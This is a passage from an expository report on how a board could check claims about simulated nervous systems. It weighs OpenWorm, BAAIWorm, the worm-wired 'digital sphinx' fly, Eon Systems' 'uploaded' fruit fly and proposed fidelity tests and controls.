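V is the cell's voltage and C is its capacity to hold charge. I_channels is the total current through four kinds of channel in the cell's membrane: one leak, two potassium and one calcium. I_syn is the current through chemical synapses, and I_gap is the current through gap junctions. I_ext is any current the modellers inject.

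OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the design document for the neural circuit, acknowledges three large approximations. All 302 neurons have the same four channels, which the modellers borrowed from a model of worm muscle because few neurons had been measured. Every chemical synapse has the same strength. Every neuron is a single sphere, so the model can't represent cells like the steering neuron Birch describes, in which different parts of one fibre do different jobs. The model's neurons therefore differ from one another almost only in their connections.

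*OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview, describes how the project combines its neural model, c302, with Sibernetic, a model of the worm's body and the fluid or gel around it. A real worm crawls by passing a wave of bending from head to tail, with the muscles on its back and belly contracting in turn. In 2018 the modellers got a circuit of command neurons and 37 motor neurons to send this wave through the simulated muscle cells.

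But the modellers supplied the rhythm themselves. They injected regular pulses of current into the front motor neuron on each side, in place of a rhythm generator that biologists have only hypothesised, and they drove the head muscles directly with an oscillating current. The rhythm entered the equation through I_ext. The circuit then carried the bend along the body, helped by extra links between neighbouring motor neurons that represented the worm's sense of its own bending. This is reasonable evidence that the circuit can pass on a wave, but not that the simulated nervous system would start crawling by itself. A board watching a video could not tell whether the circuit had produced the rhythm or only passed it on.

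OpenWorm's testing plans are stricter than this demonstration. They cover single cells, the circuit, movement, and the effects of interventions such as destroying a neuron. To pass on movement, the simulated worm must come within 15% of real worms on speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude, and also crawl or swim as appropriate. Under these plans, a model that moves correctly but fails the single-cell tests has passed the behavioural test and failed the mechanistic one. Contributors must also write down a prediction before running anything, and may not change a pass mark once they have seen the result.

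It is less clear how much of this testing has happened. OpenWorm's page on its modelling approach describes the neurons, muscles and body as "working and validated", with speed, wavelength and frequency within 15% of recordings from living worms. But the testing document lists the program for this comparison as not yet written, along with the programs for testing cells, circuits and interventions. The comparison may have relied on an older analysis toolbox, which the project says it is reviving.

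According to the same page, the simulations last 15 milliseconds. A normal worm crawls at about 0.15 millimetres a second, so it would cover roughly two thousandths of a millimetre in that time. It's hard to see how anyone could measure the frequency of a crawl from so short a run, unless the validation used longer ones. To check the claim that the result was "validated", a board would need the simulated path, the recordings, and the calculation that connects them.

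### BAAIWorm and the missing neurons

BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at the National Biomedical Imaging Center in China published in December 2024, goes further in two respects. Its neurons are divided into many compartments, each under two thousandths of a millimetre long, and have 14 types of ion channel. It also runs in a closed loop, in which the concentration of food around the virtual worm affects its neurons, the neurons contract its 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration it senses. The team reported that the virtual worm zigzags towards food much as living worms do.

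The team compared five model neurons, chosen to represent different types, with electrical recordings from living cells, and set the values of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms. For each pair of neurons, they compared the correlation between the two neurons' activity in the model with the same correlation in the animal. The mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28. That is moderate, since correlations run from −1 to 1. Because the team had tuned the connections to reproduce the recorded activity, the figure mostly measures how well the tuning worked, and a comparison with held-out data would be more informative for a board.

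Removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the worm model disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. This shows that these parts affect how the model works, but it doesn't show that the worm's particular wiring was necessary, because losing all its connections would impair almost any network.

Accounts of the model differ on its size. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron nervous system, whereas the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts 136 neurons. A 136-neuron model would cover 45% of the nervous system, well below the report's threshold for a whole brain. The model's senses are also simplified, and its behaviour is limited to finding food.

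An outside group had trouble with even that behaviour. According to an unsigned blog post, *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)*, the group spent about six weeks in the summer of 2025 reproducing and testing the model, nearly three of them getting the published code to run. It could replay the worm's movements, but its measurements of the distance to the food consistently diverged from what it expected. The post gives few details and doesn't establish whether the fault lay in the model or in the group's set-up, so it is weak evidence against BAAIWorm. It does give an idea of the work a board would take on to repeat a laboratory's test.

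### Stimulating the neurons one by one

All these models start from the wiring map, but it often fails to predict the paths signals take. A Princeton group measured the mismatch in the worm's head.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons become active under one kind of light and glow more brightly when they contain more calcium, a sign of activity. They held each worm still, lit a single neuron for a third or half of a second, and watched how the others responded over the next 30 seconds before moving to another neuron. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each. The recordings cover 186 of the head's 188 neurons and 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all those possible.

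The group called a pair functionally connected only if the second neuron responded reliably by a strict statistical test. Of the measured pairs, 1,310 (6%) passed. For many of the rest, the data were too uncertain to decide, so the true share of connected pairs in the head is probably higher. A functional connection is also not necessarily a synapse, because the signal may have passed through other cells.

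As the anatomy would suggest, neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But in a large fraction of directly wired pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably had no effect on the other.

Randi and colleagues then built a model from the connectome, estimating the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene expression. They stimulated the model's neurons one by one and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using a standard score:

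R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0.

The strengths and signs might have been wrong, so the group used a computer to find the ones that best fitted the measurements, allowing only connections on the map. The agreement improved but was still poor. This is more discouraging for modellers than the first result, because it suggests that better estimates of synapse strength would not be enough.

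Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside synapses, through chemicals that drift between cells. The group repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release many of these chemicals. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their signals followed the anatomy somewhat more closely. In normal worms, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should barely have reacted, judging by the anatomy. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The group found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through these chemicals, some of them in under a second.

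Some of the worms' signals may differ from a normal worm's, because the worms were immobile and their added genes made them sluggish. When free, they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, a fifth or less of the normal speed. The connectome model also relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But the wired pairs that didn't respond and the unwired pairs that did were measured directly, so those results don't depend on any model.

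A board can use these measurements as a demanding reference from living worms. A laboratory can stimulate its model's neurons in turn and compare the responses with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, did this for a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. OpenWorm plans to require a correlation above 0.5 with the data from normal worms, and above 0.3 for the difference between normal worms and mutants. A model with no signalling outside synapses cannot reproduce that difference, so it would fail the second requirement.

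Most current models would fail this test. The 2025 survey found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, the main chemicals that carry signals outside synapses, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, presents another model without such signalling. The omission may matter less in larger animals. Randi and colleagues note that signalling by drifting chemicals suits a very small body, and that distance might make it slower or weaker in a mammal's brain.

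### A worm connectome in a fly's body

A worm connectome alone predicts the worm poorly, so when a program containing one moves well, the movement needs another explanation. In 2026, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington built such a program as a warning. *The digital sphinx*, by Brunton, Abe and colleagues, describes how they connected the worm's wiring to the simulated body of a fruit fly and got the fly to walk. They released the program two weeks after a company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly.

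*Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits*, from 2024, had already described a walking robot with circuits modelled on *C. elegans*. The sphinx is more useful to a board because its makers chose the mismatch between wiring and body to find out what a realistic walk proves. The table lists the sphinx's parts.

| Part | Size | Where it came from | Did training change it? |
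|---|---|---|---|
| Fly body | 148 sensor readings and 42 leg actuators | Biomechanical model of a fly | No |
| Link from body to network | 148 readings to 82 sensory neurons | Random numbers | No |
| Worm network | 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons, 140 motor neurons | Worm connectome | No |
| Motor decoder | 140 motor neurons to 42 actuators | Artificial neural network | Yes |

The body runs in a physics engine, a program that calculates forces and movement. The body's sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing. The worm's sensory neurons receive random mixtures of these readings, regardless of what each neuron does in a real worm. A cell that detects smells in a real worm might receive a mix of knee angles.

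The worm network then computes the activity of its 302 neurons. Brunton and colleagues used synapse counts as connection strengths and took the signs from the chemical that each neuron releases, following BAAIWorm's method. The activity is graded, as in most real worm neurons. The decoder turns the activity of the motor neurons into a twisting force at each leg joint. The legs' movement changes the sensor readings, and the cycle repeats.

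In symbols, with some simplification:

s = R · tanh(p)

x_next = f(x, W, s)

u = D(m)

Here p is the list of 148 body readings, tanh squeezes each reading into the range from −1 to 1, and R is the random mixture that turns the results into inputs s for the sensory neurons. The network's activity is x, its wiring is W, and f is the rule that gives the activity at the next moment. Within x, m is the activity of the motor neurons, and the decoder D produces the 42 forces u.

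### Where the learning took place

The group trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and changes its settings to score higher next time. Here the score depended on how closely the virtual fly's joints followed the recorded movements of real walking flies. Training repeatedly adjusted D but did not change R or W.

Everything the model learned about walking is therefore in the decoder. The information about how flies walk came from recordings of flies, and the legs came from a model of a fly. The worm network in the middle supplied no information about flies, because training did not change it.

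The network still had a job, which was to pass on information about the legs. During walking the sensor readings repeat with every step, so the activity of the worm neurons repeats too. Different neurons peak at different moments, because each receives a different mixture of signals after a different delay. This variety is what the decoder needs. Suppose one motor neuron follows cos ωt and another follows sin ωt, where ω sets the speed of stepping. A joint that has to push hardest at some other point in the step needs a force like cos(ωt − φ), and

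cos(ωt − φ) = cos φ · cos ωt + sin φ · sin ωt

The decoder can produce this force by weighting the first neuron by cos φ and the second by sin φ. It can do the same for every joint, with a different φ for each. Real walking is less regular than a cosine, but the decoder had 140 motor neurons as inputs and could combine them nonlinearly.

This explanation doesn't depend on the worm's synapses. A network with random connections would also mix and delay the leg signals, and the decoder could learn to read those instead. Engineers have done this for decades in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network unchanged and train only the part that reads it. The network does need fairly rich activity, since a decoder couldn't use one in which every signal died out immediately. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a random network could have replaced the worm's equally well. They infer this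 from the design and don't report a run with a random network, but the inference seems sound, since the sphinx's wiring was already wrong for a fly.

Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved in the work, reached the same conclusion in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that even 300 neurons have enough randomness for someone to map their activity to a fly's legs, and that modellers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour.

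### A match that names the wrong species

If a laboratory sent a board only the video of the sphinx and its joint angles, the board would find a close match with real flies and record the program as a fly, whereas if it sent only the wiring, the board would record a worm. Either finding would be wrong if it meant that the program reproduced the animal. Brunton and colleagues say that their model is not an emulation, because an emulation has to preserve the biological meaning of its components, and they call the sphinx's neural activity uninterpretable.

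The mistake could move a program from one of Birch's categories to another, since he counts adult insects, but not worms, as sentience candidates. Walking is not one of his markers of sentience, but tending wounds is, and a laboratory could use the same method to imitate recordings of flies doing that. Conversely, if someone trained a decoder to make mouse wiring move a worm's body, a board that judged the simulation by its behaviour would take it for a worm and might apply no precautions.

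The sphinx is also a problem for Birch's view that people can take the behaviour of a neuron-by-neuron emulation at face value. It includes every neuron in a real connectome, and its makers adjusted none of the synapses. A laboratory with a similar program could truthfully tell a board that it had not tuned the brain. The board would also have to ask about everything that connects the brain to the senses and the muscles. The same is true of BAAIWorm, where the step from motor neurons to muscles matters as much as the detail inside the neurons.

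The sphinx imitates walking, and the published evidence covers only joint angles and leg coordination. A fly also avoids obstacles, grooms and decides when to stop, so the sphinx might fail a test that included these behaviours. Such a test would help a board only for a while, because a laboratory could add the same behaviours to the training data.

The sphinx does not show that every model with a trained part is worthless. Brunton and colleagues think a meaningful virtual animal is possible under certain conditions. Most importantly, the connectome's inputs and outputs must connect to the right sensors and muscles. For the fly, that requires identifying thousands of sensory and motor neurons, which researchers have only partly done. The body also needs more realistic muscles, senses and joints. Modellers should work closely with experimenters so that the model makes predictions someone can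 test in living flies. The group accepts that a model that makes such predictions can be useful before all its parts are realistic.

They also warn against training the synapses along with the decoder, which a laboratory might do to make its model more lifelike. They think this would make the problem worse, presumably because training would then alter the wiring too, and no one could say which parts still described the animal.

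### What a behavioural test must rule out

Before a board counts a behaviour as evidence of species, it has to rule out that the wrong wiring would have produced the same behaviour. The laboratory can test this by rewiring the model or substituting another species' connectome, then retraining the decoder from scratch with the same data and the same amount of computing. The retraining is essential because a decoder trained on one network will probably fail on another, so a shuffled model with the old decoder might fall over even if the original wiring contributed nothing to the walking. If the retrained control walks as well as the original, the walking is not evidence about the connectome.

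The board must also rule out that the behaviour came from inputs outside the model. For OpenWorm's crawling circuit, this means switching off the injected pulses and seeing what movement remains. The board must also rule out that the modellers trained the program on the test itself, as the Hiroshima group did with the poke. The simplest safeguard is for someone else to choose the test after the laboratory has frozen the model, with a pass mark written down in advance.

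Tests that intervene on particular neurons are harder to pass by accident. In living worms, activating the pair of AVA neurons makes the animal back up, and Randi and colleagues saw this again when they compared 11 worms engineered for the purpose with 8 normal ones. A worm model should also back up when someone activates its AVA neurons, without having been trained to. This test can't usefully be applied to the sphinx. Activating its AVA neurons would probably change how its legs move, but flies have no AVA neurons, so there is no correct response to compare with.

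OpenWorm proposes that a model should correctly predict the direction of the effect in at least 70% of published interventions. How demanding this is depends on the number of interventions in the test. If each effect has only two possible directions, random guessing would reach 70% about one time in six with ten interventions, and about one time in 300 with fifty. A board that adopts such a rule should set the number of interventions along with the pass mark.

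## The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking across a sandpit towards slices of banana. Dust builds up on the fly, so it stops to clean itself, then walks on and begins to eat. Dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it, above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". A couple of days later the company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

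Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A board might therefore soon have to assess a similar claim about a mammal.

### What the founders said

Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder, called the fly the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors" in a post that Futurism covered. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), describing "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He wrote that this had required only the graph of connections, the number of synapses in each connection, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

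Andregg cautioned that the scan behind the connectome covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons that move the body. He added that the model neurons have no rule for changing their connections, so the fly can't form long-term memories. He also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and that Eon takes the possibility that it experiences something seriously enough to be working on a richer environment for it. The advisers he thanked included Sandberg.

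Andregg later told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026) that he and his colleagues think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". In the same article, Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal. Andregg replied to his critics that there are different levels of uploading. But Preserving Hope's newsletter article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that if a partial copy counts as an upload, so does any earlier model built on a connectome. A board can set aside the word "upload" and ask which parts of the program come from a fly and what those parts do.

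### Which parts came from the connectome

Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems published a much more cautious technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the work as mainly an integration of existing brain and body models.

Philip Shiu, now a senior scientist at Eon, and his former collaborators built the central brain model. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), they turned FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The visual system is a separate model by Lappalainen and colleagues, who took its wiring from a connectome and trained it on a visual task. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that another group built from an X-ray scan of a real one.

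| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from | Does it come from a connectome? |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | Shiu and colleagues | Yes, with simplified neurons |
| Visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues | The wiring does; training supplied other values |
| Link from the virtual world to the brain | Known taste and touch neurons | The neurons do; Eon chose how strongly to activate them |
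| Link from the brain to the body | A handful of known output neurons | The neurons do; Eon set their effects by hand |
| Leg movements | Existing NeuroMechFly controllers, slightly modified for walking | No |
| Body with 87 joints | NeuroMechFly | No |

These parts form a closed loop. Virtual sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of the chosen output neurons and turns it into commands for the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

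Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, and others start grooming. A living fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon Systems uses only a few. It compares them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let people predict where the car will go without simulating its engine.

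In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements. Eon simulates none of them. The controllers, which their makers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs instead. So the brain model affects when the virtual fly walks, turns, grooms and eats, but it does not compute the leg movements.

Feeding is the best supported of the three behaviours in the video. FlyWire includes both the sugar-sensing neurons and the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so in the model a signal can travel from one to the other entirely through mapped wiring. For grooming, the mapped path starts at the antennae and ends at the descending neurons. Walking also depends on descending neurons, and the controllers supply nearly everything a viewer would notice about it.

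The flickering activity in the brain model is weaker evidence than it looks. Eon calls the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative" because it does not substantially influence what the fly does. Neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons in the model, but the virtual body does not yet flee.

Eon admits other limits. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing, although they change how a living fly responds to the same taste. The 15-millisecond exchange may be too slow for some behaviours. Eon also says that nobody should yet take the results as proof that wiring alone can recover everything a fly does, which is hard to reconcile with Andregg's list of four ingredients.

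A board could find a further problem by reading the 2024 paper. Every neuron in Shiu's model is silent until something activates it, so with no input the whole brain does nothing. A living fly wanders even when it tastes nothing. In its post, Eon says that invisible taste cues guide the virtual fly to its food, but doesn't give their strength or say whether anything else activates oDN1. If someone had switched that neuron on directly, the fly's forward motion would come from outside the model, like the rhythm that OpenWorm's modellers injected.

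### Where the accuracy figure came from

Andregg did not say what the 91% measured. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained to The Verge that the technical post didn't explain it either. Shiu and colleagues report the same figure in the 2024 paper, where 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on living flies.

The model behind those predictions is simple. When one neuron spikes, it changes the input to the next by

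w = s · n · 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses between them and s is +1 if the first neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The group took n from FlyWire and s from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. Thresholds, time constants and the like came from earlier work on flies and are the same for every neuron. The modellers tuned only the 0.275, choosing it so that a strong taste of sugar would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum. When they raised or lowered it by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88% or 85%. With so little tuning, there isn't much room for the model to have memorised the answers.

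Most of the predictions concerned feeding. To test the largest group, the researchers bred flies in which red light activates a single type of neuron, covering 106 types in the brain's feeding region. They glued each fly to a glass slide, turned on the light and watched whether the proboscis lifted. In the model, they activated the same neurons at 50 spikes a second and checked whether MN9 fired at all.

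| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the other figure in the coverage. Wissner-Gross, quoted by Human Progress, wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" and described it as a brain without a body. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* repeated the number.

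The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these neuron types don't lift the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. A fairer summary is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do lift it, with one false positive.

Without this screen, accuracy was 84% by the group's own count, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions, which were often harder. The model correctly identified all ten cell types that earlier experiments had found to respond to sugar, but only three of the five that flies need to extend the proboscis towards it. At least one of its predictions was unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood class of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the researchers activated them in living flies, the flies extended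 the proboscis to weak sugar less often.

Shiu and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one out of 100 with the shuffled wiring. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, since the modellers had chosen the 0.275 to make it respond to sugar. Even so, the control is much better evidence that the wiring matters than anything in Eon's video.

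The model also makes systematic mistakes. It missed neurons that seem to work by releasing others from inhibition, because activating an inhibitory neuron can do nothing if the cells it inhibits are already silent. It also missed a neuron that probably signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

### Why the figure does not describe the virtual fly

The 2024 experiments tested a brain model with no body, before Eon built its demonstration. The 164 predictions covered feeding and antennal grooming. None concerned walking, steering, the links Eon made by hand, the walking controllers, or the virtual fly's path to its food. Another group had used the model to find neurons that regulate walking, but the 91% does not include that work.

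The figure also counts predictions, most of them about whether one kind of neuron affects one output, rather than moments when the model did what a fly would do. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's actual firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they prefer to interpret broad differences between conditions. But in Eon's demonstration, the firing rate of a descending neuron has to set how sharply the fly turns, so a model could get every yes-or-no prediction right and still steer the fly wrongly.

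To get a real accuracy figure for the virtual fly, someone would have to film living flies in a similar arena, with sugar and dust in comparable places, and decide in advance what to compare. The measures might include the time to reach the food, the paths taken, and how often the flies stop to groom. Bates told The Verge that the virtual fly needed comparison with real data on clearly defined metrics. Nothing Eon published in March 2026 contains such a comparison.

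### The Carboncopies Foundation's objection

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* defines an emulation as an artificial system that reproduces all the relevant behaviours of another system by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. For a whole brain, the relevant behaviours are the cognitive processes its activity produces. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, but the word "relevant" makes the test depend on the emulation's purpose. Errors in the compass neurons that may not matter to someone who wants to steer a robot would certainly matter to someone who hopes to upload a person.

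The foundation argues that the virtual body hides the brain model's failures. The controllers already produce a stable walk, so they can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal-looking step. The result might still look like a fly even if a random number generator or a model of another animal's brain replaced the fly brain model. The digital sphinx built by Brunton and colleagues is an example that uses a worm's wiring.

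The comparison to a random generator is slightly exaggerated. A random generator would produce good steps, but it would also make the fly groom when there was no dust and feed where there was no food, whereas the video shows the right behaviour starting at roughly the right time. Preserving Hope has a better comparison, a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. That script would produce much the same video. Carboncopies adds that the arena may be so simple that only one behaviour makes sense at each moment, in which case the brain model never has to choose. Hobbyists' fly programs had the same weakness later that year. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that one virtual fly could play a video game only on the track used to train it.

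The foundation wants validation to measure how closely the emulation matches a living fly instead of whether it succeeds at a task. If a living fly would have missed the food, the emulation should miss it too. The foundation suggests checking whether the digital fly has a living fly's internal compass, whether its behaviour changes with its internal state in the same way, and whether it carries a particular individual's memories. If it doesn't, the foundation says, it is a generic model and not an upload.

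A board could use some of this now. The fly's compass, a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing, is well studied, and Shiu and colleagues note that a similar integrate-and-fire model has reproduced it. Eon has not published a test of whether its virtual fly does the same. But Carboncopies also wants the model's 100,000 or more neurons to fire in the same patterns as in a living fly, which nobody can check with current recordings. Its last criterion, individual memories, distinguishes an upload from a model of a typical fly. A rule about species would not need that criterion, because a model of a typical fly would be enough.

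### A battery of functional tests

Linssen and Koene, two members of the same foundation, proposed a way to test emulations a year before Eon's demonstration. They define fidelity as how well a model's behaviour matches that of the original individual or of typical brains. They want to measure it with a large set of tests in two groups.

Tests of network dynamics would compare the model's activity with a living brain's. They would cover how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons tend to fire together, whether activity patterns recur, and how the network behaves with and without a stimulus.

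The other group would test behaviour and cognition. Linssen and Koene are thinking of emulated people, so they use standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language, motor skill and similar abilities. In one of these, the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. They would also ask about the person's own memories. The emulation should perform as the original person would, so if that person had dyslexia, the emulation should have trouble reading too.

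A board would have to replace most of these tests for a fly, but it could keep their structure. It could replace the maze for people with a search for food, and the word list with a test of whether the fly learns to avoid a smell paired with a shock. Eon's fly would fail the second test if it were given a day after the shocks, because its connections never change.

Linssen and Koene doubt that anyone can easily reduce the results to one number. No standard battery exists, and it isn't clear which tests are necessary, which overlap, or what score would be adequate. Nobody can generally tell what a pattern of spikes means, so a mismatch may be hard to interpret. A model's design choices also interact, and several errors too small to notice separately may matter together. People will reasonably disagree about which differences are worth removing.

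A simple example shows why this matters for a tripwire. Suppose a board combines a score N for network activity with a score B for behaviour:

F = a · N + (1 − a) · B

Suppose one model scores 0.9 on activity and 0.3 on behaviour, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If a, the weight on activity, is 0.7, the first model gets 0.72 overall and the second 0.52. If a is 0.3, they get 0.48 and 0.68. A tripwire at 0.6 would catch one model or the other, depending on a weight that no experiment can settle. A separate threshold for each kind of test would be safer. The 2025 State of Brain Emulation Report also kept its ten ratings separate.

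They also want the tests checked for reliability, meaning that a repeated test gives consistent results, and validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For choices such as the size of a time step, they suggest comparing alternative versions of the model. Eon could easily do this by making the brain and body exchange signals every 5 milliseconds instead of every 15. If the fly then behaved differently, the original behaviour would partly be a product of the timing.

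Even a comprehensive battery of tests is, in their words, "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity. They still want legal and ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of standardised tests, because they worry that companies will sell cheap emulations that leave emulated people impaired. They suggest that rules on minimum fidelity could work like human rights laws.

This difference affects how far a board can trust the results. A company selling emulations wants high scores, so a board enforcing a legal minimum has to guard against exaggeration. A laboratory facing a tripwire may want low scores, which it could get by switching off part of the model before the test. Linssen and Koene mention that psychologists can design tests to detect people who fake bad results, but a board would do better to choose for itself which version of the model to test.

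### What a board could conclude about Eon's fly

The board would first have to choose what to compare the program with. The sensible choice would be a typical adult fly rather than the original individual, because the brain wiring and the body come from different animals and Eon has published no record of how either animal behaved.

By that standard, the published material supports a limited finding about species, which is that the central brain's wiring comes from an adult fruit fly. The sources differ on the model's size, with about 140,000 neurons in Eon's post and 127,400 in the 2024 paper. The board could also accept that the brain model captures part of how flies start to feed and groom, because the evidence for that is good.

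The available evidence does not establish that the wiring produced the walking, that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time, or that activity across its brain resembles a real fly's. There are no results to assess for most of Linssen and Koene's tests.

Both proposed rules could be applied before those results are known. Sandberg's principle would apply because Eon plainly tried to copy a fly's brain. The video shows none of the markers of sentience that Birch gives as examples, so it would not make the program a sentience candidate. But Birch would require a licence even for a small risk of creating one, and Eon's chief executive could hardly argue that there was no risk, since he says the program is conscious in a limited sense.

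To go further, the board would need to request:

- **The code that joins the brain to the body.** The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon had released the code for the brain model but not this part, which is the new one.
- **The hand-made settings.** For every link between the brain and the virtual world, Eon should give the value it chose, the reason, and any changes it made after seeing the fly move.
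- **The exact brain model.** This includes the version of FlyWire, the number of neurons, and anything that activates neurons apart from the fly's senses.
- **Complete recordings of all runs.** They should include failed runs, with the spikes, the commands and the body's movements on the same clock, so that the board can see what started each behaviour.
- **Control runs.** Eon should replace the brain model with a shuffled one and with a simple script, and give each the same chance to have its settings adjusted.
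- **A comparison with living flies.** Someone outside the company should choose the measures and the arena after Eon has frozen the model.

Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, similarly told The Verge that he would have expected a technical report detailed enough for other scientists to reproduce the work. Eon said in its post that it was drafting its own framework for specifying emulation fidelity and would ask for comments. A board could use such a framework to organise the company's evidence, but the board should set the pass marks itself.

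## An untrained fly connectome tested with rewired controls

Seven months after Eon's video, a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran many of the checks that a board would have wanted from Eon. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a fly connectome into a virtual body without training any of it. They wrote down the pass criteria in advance, and also ran the same program with its connections shuffled, with part of the brain removed and with the senses disconnected. This is probably the fullest published example of how to verify a simulated fly.

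### A brain and nerve cord with nothing fitted

The wiring comes from the Brain And Nerve Cord connectome, a map of one adult female fly. Unlike Eon's map, which covered only the brain, it includes the nerve cord, so a signal can travel from a smell neuron to a leg motor neuron without leaving the map. The model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. About 6,400 of the cells counted as neurons are actually glia and other cells. The group left them in to test the connectome exactly as published, and they hardly ever fire.

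Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Minnick and colleagues kept all the parameter values that Shiu and colleagues used in 2024, including the synapse strength, which Shiu's group had tuned so that sugar would activate MN9, the proboscis motor neuron. Any test of sugar in the new model therefore partly repeats that tuning with a different fly's wiring.

The body is NeuroMechFly, the same one Eon used. Two hand-written rules connect it to the network, and they run once every 50 milliseconds.

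The input rule compares the odour on the left of the head, L, with the odour on the right, R:

a = (L − R) / (average of L and R), limited to between −1 and 1

Smell neurons on the left then fire at 120 + 80a spikes a second and those on the right at 120 − 80a. The two rates always add up to 240, so the network receives the direction of the odour but not its strength. Dark shapes in the upper part of the fly's view activate neurons that detect approaching objects.

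Under the output rule, the activity of each leg's motor neurons sets the size of that leg's steps. A controller supplied with the body produces the stepping itself. To steer by smell, the program works out which side has the stronger odour and multiplies the turn by a number called the valence:

v = (A − B) / N, limited to between −1.5 and 1.5

A and B are counts of spikes from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for remembering smells. A counts spikes from neurons whose activation attracts living flies, and B counts spikes from those whose activation repels them. N is a constant. The virtual fly turns towards the odour if v is positive and away from it if v is negative. If v is near zero, the odour has no effect on the fly's path.

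Both rules are fixed and have no trained part, so they can't be trained the way Brunton and colleagues trained the part connecting a worm's wiring to a fly's body to make the body walk.

### Fifteen pathways with known jobs

Before using the body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose function is known from experiments on flies. For each pathway, they activated a set of neurons in the model and measured the response of a target, such as a motor neuron. They repeated every test nine times and also ran each one on a rewired twin of the model. In the twin, every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, but its partners are random.

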